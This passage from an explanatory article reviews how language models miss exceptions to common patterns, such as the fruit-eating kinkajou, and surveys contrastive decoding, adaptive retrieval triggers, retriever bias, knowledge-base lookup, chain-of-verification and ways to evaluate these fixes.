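CoDA changed Llama 2 7B's scores on five general tests by between −1.8 and +2.2 points, so it did little overall harm. But average scores can't show whether CoDA made the model worse at questions where the default answer is right.

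### Why voting fails

The version of self-consistency tested here takes several answers from the model and asks it to pick the most consistent one. It scored below greedy decoding in 9 of 14 comparisons, though usually by only a point or so, and some of those differences may be due to chance.

Voting helps when errors are scattered and the right answer is the most common one. An overshadowed model tends to repeat the same wrong answer, like the model that answered "fruit" in only 30% of its attempts, so collecting more answers makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong one.

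### When the default is right

Suppose the question asks for a famous Canadian researcher in machine learning, so the famous name is now correct. That name has a probability of 0.65 with "Canadian" and 0.60 without it, so it scores 0.08. A Canadian physicist who has never worked on machine learning has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.008, and scores 0.92. The physicist ranks higher despite being much less likely. CoDA is supposed to avoid this by subtracting only when the model is ignoring a word, so its unclear detection step is a serious weakness.

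The method could also fail if the model has never learned the exception. If it has stored nothing about the kinkajou's diet, masking "kinkajou" should barely change the probabilities of "meat" and "fruit". Both scores would then be near zero, so tiny, irrelevant differences could decide the answer.

A related method, context-aware decoding, reduces the first problem by giving more weight to the original prediction:

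score(y) = (1 + α) log p(y|X) − α log p(y|X′)

In this method, X′ leaves out a whole passage instead of one word, and α sets the strength of the subtraction. But the formula also applies to the examples here. With α at 1, it picks the correct name in both the African and the Canadian example. As α grows, its ranking approaches CoDA's.

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested context-aware decoding on six somewhat newer open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The method raised the average score by 7.8 points when the passage contradicted what the models had learned, but lowered it by 2.1 points when the passage agreed, turning 12% of the correct answers into errors. The losses were larger when the model would probably have given the same correct answer by default, without the passage.

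Lee and colleagues largely avoided this by letting the model answer normally first. Their program keeps the answer if it appears in the passage and tries contrastive decoding only if it doesn't. It also rejects replacements that just repeat the model's memory when the passage supports a different answer. This raised scores by 12.5 points when the passage contradicted the model and by 2.3 when it agreed, and it made only 4 of 24,639 correct answers wrong. But the program needs a passage to check against, so it can't help with an exception stored only in the weights. It could also wrongly accept "meat" as the kinkajou's food if a zoo's feeding sheet listed meat for the lions and fruit for the kinkajou.

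### How strongly to subtract

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from context-aware decoding in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*. With α at 1, the method lowered Llama 3 8B's share of exactly correct answers on one set of ordinary questions from 31.6% to 14.8%. Some answers ran too long, and others stopped early, such as "Alexander" for Alexander Fleming. Lee and colleagues had chosen the strength on separate questions and used models trained to follow instructions, which may explain why they saw gains.

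Jiang and colleagues also gave models false passages about facts the models could otherwise state correctly. The models mostly followed the passages even with greedy decoding, scoring 1–5%, and none of the four contrastive methods scored above 3.3%. For example, all four models answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but answered "Lyon" when a passage named Lyon as the capital.

At each token, the researchers' method compares the model's highest probability with and without the passage and favors the more confident prediction. It raised scores on the false passages to 16–33%. On the same test with true passages, it stayed within 4 points of greedy decoding or beat it. It lowered accuracy more on one set of ordinary questions with true passages, where Qwen2.5 7B's share of exactly correct answers fell from 60.4% to 48.4%. Confidence is also a poor guide to exceptions, because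 models can be very confident in a wrong default.

*Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) reports that a newer contrastive method gained an average of 6.5 points over greedy decoding on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. These tests all used methods related to CoDA, so they don't show how well CoDA itself would work on current models.

Another way to estimate the default is to use fame directly. For multiple-choice questions, Abdallah and colleagues divide each option's probability by an estimate of how much its popularity raised it. They report gains of up to 54.1 points when the wrong options are famous. In their hardest condition, though, every wrong option is more popular than the right answer, so always picking the least popular option would score 100%. That rule would get every question wrong if the right answer were the most popular. The researchers warn that simply penalising popularity can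 do harm, because popularity is sometimes a useful clue.

All these forms of subtraction need the model's probabilities for each candidate. Most commercial services don't give users those probabilities, so only the services' developers could add the method.

### Moving toward the default

The opposite adjustment gives some indirect support for the idea behind contrastive decoding. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, wanted to stop a large model from copying copyrighted text. They kept its predictions close to those of a small model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, by combining the two:

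p(y) ∝ p<sub>small</sub>(y)<sup>w</sup> × p<sub>large</sub>(y)<sup>1−w</sup>

At each token, a limit on how far the result may differ from the small model's prediction determines the weight w, which is between 0 and 1. This method adds the small model's influence, whereas the original contrastive decoding subtracts it.

When He and colleagues paired Llama 3.1 70B with a 1.8-billion-parameter model, a tight limit made biographies less accurate. As they loosened the limit, accuracy recovered quickly for people often mentioned in text and more slowly for people rarely mentioned. In one example, the large model correctly described IU as a South Korean singer born in Seoul. Under a tight limit, the two models together gave her correct date of birth but called her American and said she was born in Los Angeles.

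The method only partly explains the lower accuracy on rarely mentioned people. The large model was also less reliable about them when it wrote without any limit, and loosening the limit couldn't supply facts the model didn't have.

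## How can a system be made to check for exceptions before it answers?

Subtracting the default can't produce an exception the model never stored, and more varied training text helps only if someone retrains the model. Looking the fact up avoids both problems. But lookups take time and cost money, and a misleading document can turn a correct answer into an error. Designers therefore have to decide when the system should check, as well as how.

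### Checking when the subject is obscure

Retrieval means fetching documents and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, introduced the idea of deciding for each question whether to retrieve. They built PopQA, a test of about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact from Wikidata, such as people's occupations and films' directors. They measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views.

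GPT-3 answered about 35% of the questions correctly without help, but only 19% of those about the 4,000 least popular subjects. The researchers then gave it one Wikipedia paragraph per question, chosen by a search program called Contriever:

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right without it | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without it | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected GPT-3's wrong answers on 17% of the questions and made its right answers wrong on 10%. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the first group but only 14% of the second. Retrieval helped most on obscure subjects. It helped little on popular subjects, where GPT-3 often answered correctly without it, and sometimes made the answers worse.

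Mallen and colleagues therefore had the system retrieve only when a subject's page views fell below a threshold. For each kind of fact, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a set of practice questions. The best version, which also used background paragraphs that GPT-3 wrote, scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best system that treated all questions alike.

These models are old, and the best threshold may differ between models. The smaller models in the study did best when they retrieved almost every time. Among newer models, Giordano and Razniewski found that popularity affected Llama 4 Scout much less than GPT-5.4.

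A popularity threshold also misses famous subjects with one unexpected attribute. When someone asked ChatGPT for politicians born in New York, it included Hillary Clinton, who represented New York in the Senate but was born in Chicago. Her page views are so high that a system with a threshold would not have looked her up.

Mallen and colleagues choose the threshold for accuracy, which creates another problem for exceptions. Suppose the default is right for 950 of 1,000 animals, and a model with retrieval gets 90% right whether or not the animal is an exception. With retrieval, the model would answer 900 questions correctly, including 45 of the 50 exceptions. Always guessing the default would get 950 right but miss all 50 exceptions, so a threshold chosen for accuracy would turn retrieval off completely. This could happen with some kinds of fact in PopQA. Models answered questions about countries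 fairly well however obscure the subject was, probably because they could guess from names, and they often answered "red" to questions about colour.

### Checking when the model is unsure

A system can instead check when the model seems uncertain. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods of deciding when to retrieve, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six tests. Some methods measure how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Others generate several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ.

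Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, used the same model and tests but based the decision on information about the question, such as the popularity of its subject. They also tried the model's own ratings of how much it knew about each subject, which they collected in advance. The table gives accuracy on two of the tests, with the share of questions that triggered retrieval in brackets:

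| When the system retrieves | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 44.6% (0%) | 63.6% (0%) |
| Always | 49.6% (100%) | 61.0% (100%) |
| Subject is unpopular | 49.8% (92%) | 63.2% (15%) |
| Model rates its knowledge as poor | 49.6% (95%) | 63.0% (28%) |
| Model's answers disagree | 51.2% (58%) | 64.6% (22%) |
| Only when retrieval would help | 60.8% (55%) | 73.6% (36%) |

The last row shows what a perfect trigger would achieve, and no real trigger came close. The popularity trigger mostly learned to retrieve nearly always on one test and rarely on the other. It did not beat the better of "always" and "never" by more than 0.2 points on any of the six tests. The disagreement trigger did slightly better, but with 500 questions a gain of one or two points could easily be chance.

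A model can also estimate popularity itself, without page views. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this with the open model OLMo. One is to prompt the model three times for a score from 0 to 1,000 and average the results. The other is to prompt it to choose the more popular of two subjects, then turn many such comparisons into a ranking. Ni and colleagues, who used popularity to correct models' confidence, call the model's own estimates a reasonable alternative to outside counts. But even with perfect estimates, a system that skips the check for famous subjects would not check Hillary Clinton.

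*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gave a provisional answer and stated its confidence. If the confidence was below a set level, the program fetched up to five passages and asked again. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely its words matched the reference answer. The average score was 0.401 without retrieval, 0.467 with retrieval every time and 0.483 with retrieval only when confidence was low. Retrieving only when confidence was low reduced the number of passages by 20%, but asking for confidence raised the total number of tokens by 28%.

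Choosing when to retrieve may explain little of the gain over retrieving every time. The program retrieved whenever GPT-5.5 reported less than complete confidence, which happened on at least 96% of the questions in every test. Yet GPT-5.5 gained 0.016 on average, the same as the average across all three models. On one test it gained 0.015 even though the program retrieved for every question, so that gain must have come from differences between the prompts or from chance.

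*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes other triggers, based on a question's complexity or the model's internal states. It also describes Self-RAG, which trains a model to produce markers that indicate whether it needs a document and whether the document is relevant and supports the answer.

Uncertainty is a poor trigger for an exception check, because a model can be confident and consistent even when a common pattern suppresses a rarer fact. The kinkajou, for example, belongs to the order Carnivora but eats mostly fruit. A model that answers "meat" every time when asked what it eats would not trigger a lookup, although one that alternates between two film directors would.

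A better trigger might test whether the answer depends on the subject. The system could prompt the model for what a member of Carnivora mostly eats, then for what a kinkajou mostly eats. If both answers are "meat", the model may not have used any information about kinkajous. The test would also flag nearly every ordinary carnivore, so it would save few lookups. It would be most useful for attributes known to have exceptions, or where missing an exception does serious harm.

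### Finding the right passage

Search programs for language models are called retrievers. Most modern ones turn questions and passages into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. They can miss a relevant passage when the embeddings don't reflect its connection to the question.

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measured how often this happens. They took pairs of related things from Wikidata, such as a church and Romanesque architecture. They used the description of one as the query and mixed the description of the other with 799 unrelated ones. Each entity's score is the share of its queries that found it:

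RPS = queries that place the entity in the top 50 / all queries related to the entity

Contriever, the retriever that Mallen and colleagues used, averaged about 11%, while ranking at random would average about 6%. More capable retrievers did better, but each still rarely found some entities.

A question about the kinkajou would probably fare better than these figures suggest, because it contains the animal's name. The queries in this test described something related to the entity and often wouldn't have named it. The score also doesn't measure popularity. Taghavi and colleagues support the link with obscure subjects by citing earlier work, in which embedding-based retrievers did well mainly on common entities and did worse overall than programs that match words. Mallen and colleagues also found that word matching beat Contriever on PopQA's least popular subjects, although Contriever did better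 overall.

ARGUS, the remedy that Taghavi and colleagues propose, predicts which entities a retriever will miss. It then adds copies of the documents that mention them, with the opening paragraphs of relevant Wikipedia articles attached. Across eight retrievers, ARGUS improved ranking quality on three sets of tests by an average of 3.4, 6.8 and 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

It is less clear how much the predictions contribute. With one retriever, ARGUS flagged 95% of the entities in one set of tests, so it barely differed from adding text for all of them. The paper also gives two different scores for adding text for every entity, though ARGUS beats both. An opening paragraph also may not mention an animal's unusual diet.

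Retrievers can also favour the default answer. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) gave eight retrievers questions about many kinds of fact, such as occupations, employers and birthplaces. Each question came with two passages that differed only in the answer, such as Mukul Roy "has citizenship in India" and Mukul Roy "has citizenship in Bulgaria". Both passages address the question equally well, so a retriever without this bias would rank the passage with its expected answer higher in about half of the pairs. The eight retrievers did so in 62.5% to 94.6% of pairs, and the highest figure came from the largest model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

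The researchers then changed the passage containing the expected answer so that it no longer answered the question. In the citizenship example, that passage said Roy had died in India, while the other said he was a citizen of Bulgaria. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the irrelevant passage higher 65% of the time, and the other retrievers did so 37–57% of the time.

These percentages don't measure how often retrieval goes wrong in practice. Avigad and colleagues used only pairs where the retriever's underlying model already favoured the true answer over an alternative that was usually false. But on questions with several correct answers, the retrievers still tended to favour the same answers as their underlying models. A retriever whose model associates carnivores with meat might therefore rank a passage about hunting above one about kinkajous eating figs. A short, neutral search such as "kinkajou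 diet", combined with word matching, should reduce this risk.

### Looking up a single value

A knowledge base stores facts as separate entries, so a program can request one value without ranking passages. Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *KARLA*, trained small Qwen3 models to request values while writing. When the model is about to state a fact, it generates a query naming the subject and the relation, such as Paris and population. A program looks up the value in the YAGO knowledge base and inserts it into the text before the model continues.

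On PopQA's questions about obscure subjects, this raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 23% to 81%. Putting all the subject's YAGO entries in the prompt raised it only to 56%. The test suits the method, though, because PopQA's questions come from Wikidata, YAGO's main source, so YAGO probably contained most of the answers.

Another experiment resembles the problem of exceptions more closely. Crespin and colleagues took 400 entities and replaced the facts about each with those of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might get London's population and area. The models had to give the new facts:

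| How the model received the facts | Least popular quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most popular quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KARLA | 97.3% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Entries in the prompt | 89.1% | 93.2% | 92.3% | 77.8% |

When the new facts were in the prompt, accuracy was lowest for the most famous entities, which a popularity threshold would leave unchecked. The model sometimes gave the answer from its training instead of the one in the prompt. The new facts were false, however, and a model may be more likely to use a true exception.

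KARLA can look up only the kinds of fact it was trained on, 99 of them for YAGO. If an entry is missing, the model answers from memory, which could produce the typical answer again. A system meant to catch exceptions should instead abstain or mark the answer as a guess. KARLA also picks a value at random when there are several, so for an animal listed as eating fruit and insects, it might answer only "insects".

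### Having the model question its own draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its answers without any outside source. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test the facts in it, answers them, and revises the draft. In the example about New York politicians, one question was "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" The model answered Chicago and left her out of the final list.

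The checking questions work better if the model answers them without its draft in the prompt, because otherwise it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. The researchers tested this with Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, on 56 questions like the one about politicians. Only 17% of the names in its ordinary lists were correct. This rose to 29% when the model checked its answers with the draft in the prompt, and to 36% when it answered the checking questions without the draft. When asked about each name separately, the model was right about 70% of the time, so it had evidently learned many facts that it didn't use when writing the lists.

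Checking also removed some correct names. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct ones fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

Open questions such as "Where was she born?" worked slightly better than yes-or-no questions. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names were correct with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT agreed with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether it was right or wrong, so asking "Does the kinkajou eat meat?" would be a poor check.

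Chain-of-verification helps less when the original question asks for a single fact. If someone asks what the kinkajou eats and the model drafts "meat", the natural checking question is the original one, and the model may repeat its mistake. The method also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. On biographies, a system with web search still did better on the rarest facts.

Another approach is to have the model list a category's exceptions before it answers about one member. None of the experiments described earlier tested this, so they offer only indirect evidence of how well it would work. Prompting models to consider opposites sometimes helped, but warning them about altered pictures helped little.

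A prompt like this could also cause false alarms, just as mentioning dehorned sheep made GPT-3.5 much less likely to conclude that other sheep had horns.

### One question from start to finish

These methods can be combined. Suppose someone asks what the kinkajou mostly eats, and the model's first answer is "meat".

1. **Name the category and the default.** The kinkajou belongs to Carnivora, and most members eat meat. The first answer matches the default, so it is weak evidence that the model knows anything about kinkajous.
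2. **Ask which members depart from the default.** The model might list the giant panda and the red panda. This shows that the rule has exceptions, which is a reason to continue. It doesn't show that the kinkajou follows the rule, because models often leave out lesser-known examples.
3. **Look up this member's attribute.** The system searches for "kinkajou diet" in a new prompt that contains neither the draft nor the list. It then checks that the passage describes what kinkajous eat, since one about carnivores in general would only repeat the default.
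4. **Answer or abstain.** If a reliable source lists fruit, the system answers "fruit". If the source lists meat, it keeps its first answer. If it finds nothing, it can decline, or explain that most members of the order eat meat but that it found no information about this one.

In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a reference work's entry reporting an exception raised the probability that there was one from 5% to 98%. On the same assumptions, an entry reporting the usual feature lowers it from 5% to about 0.5%. A search that finds nothing leaves it near 5%, so the model shouldn't treat an empty result as confirmation of the typical answer.

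### What the checks cost

The table compares four rules for when to check for exceptions, using an invented example of 950 regular cases and 50 exceptions. In it, the model always gives the default answer when it doesn't check. When it does check, a lookup corrects 90% of the exceptions but makes the model wrongly report an exception in 2% of the regular cases. The "low confidence" rule flags 10 exceptions and 100 regular cases, and the "suspicious default" rule flags 40 exceptions and 200 regular cases.

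| When to check | Lookups | Exceptions right | False alarms | Total right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Low confidence | 110 | 9 | 2 | 957 |
| Suspicious default | 240 | 36 | 4 | 982 |
| Always | 1,000 | 45 | 19 | 976 |

Checking suspicious defaults gives the best total here. Checking everything catches nine more exceptions but causes 15 more false alarms and needs about four times as many lookups. If missing an exception does ten times the harm of a false alarm, checking everything does less harm: 69 units (19 false alarms and 5 missed exceptions), compared with 144 for checking suspicious defaults (4 false alarms and 14 missed exceptions). Checking everything may be worthwhile for drug allergies but not for animal trivia.

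The results depend heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the system checked every case, false alarms in more than 4.7% of regular cases would outnumber the 45 corrected exceptions. On PopQA, retrieval made about 29% of GPT-3's correct answers wrong (10 of every 34). At that rate, checking every case would spoil about 280 regular answers to correct at most 50 exceptions. Newer models and better searches should reduce this damage, as should a rule that keeps the first answer unless the passage clearly states something else.

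### How to evaluate a fix

A test of any of these methods should score exceptions and regular cases separately. In the invented set, checking suspicious defaults raises overall accuracy only from 95.0% to 98.2% but raises accuracy on exceptions from 0% to 72%.

The two groups also need to be similar in other ways. If the exceptions are more obscure than the regular cases, retrieval may help with them only because it helps with obscure subjects in general. Each exception should have a regular partner from the same category, with similar popularity and the same wording. The kinkajou's partner could be the grison, a South American relative of the weasel that hunts small animals, if their page views are similar. Avigad and colleagues followed the same principle in their passage pairs, keeping the wording fixed and changing only the answer.

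Measuring a change requires enough pairs. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way with 50 exceptions, and about 5 points with 400.

Sah and colleagues also compared their trigger with a program that retrieved for the same number of questions but chose them at random, which tests whether the trigger picks useful ones. The trigger scored 0.483 and the random version scored 0.459. But the random version reused answers from the runs that always or never retrieved, so part of the difference may again come from the prompts. Running both versions with identical prompts would make the comparison fair.

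It also helps to measure each stage of the check separately. If the trigger flags 80% of exceptions, the search finds the right passage for 75% of those, and the model uses the passage correctly 90% of the time, the system handles 54% of exceptions correctly. Improving the trigger alone could raise that to at most 67.5%. Giving the model the right passage directly would show how often it ignores the exception.

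Finally, the results should separate wrong answers from refusals. A system that declined every question about obscure animals would never give a wrong answer about the exceptions among them, but it would also be useless for the regular cases. Reporting the shares of right, wrong and declined answers for both exceptions and regular cases would show whether the system had learned to find exceptions or only to decline questions.
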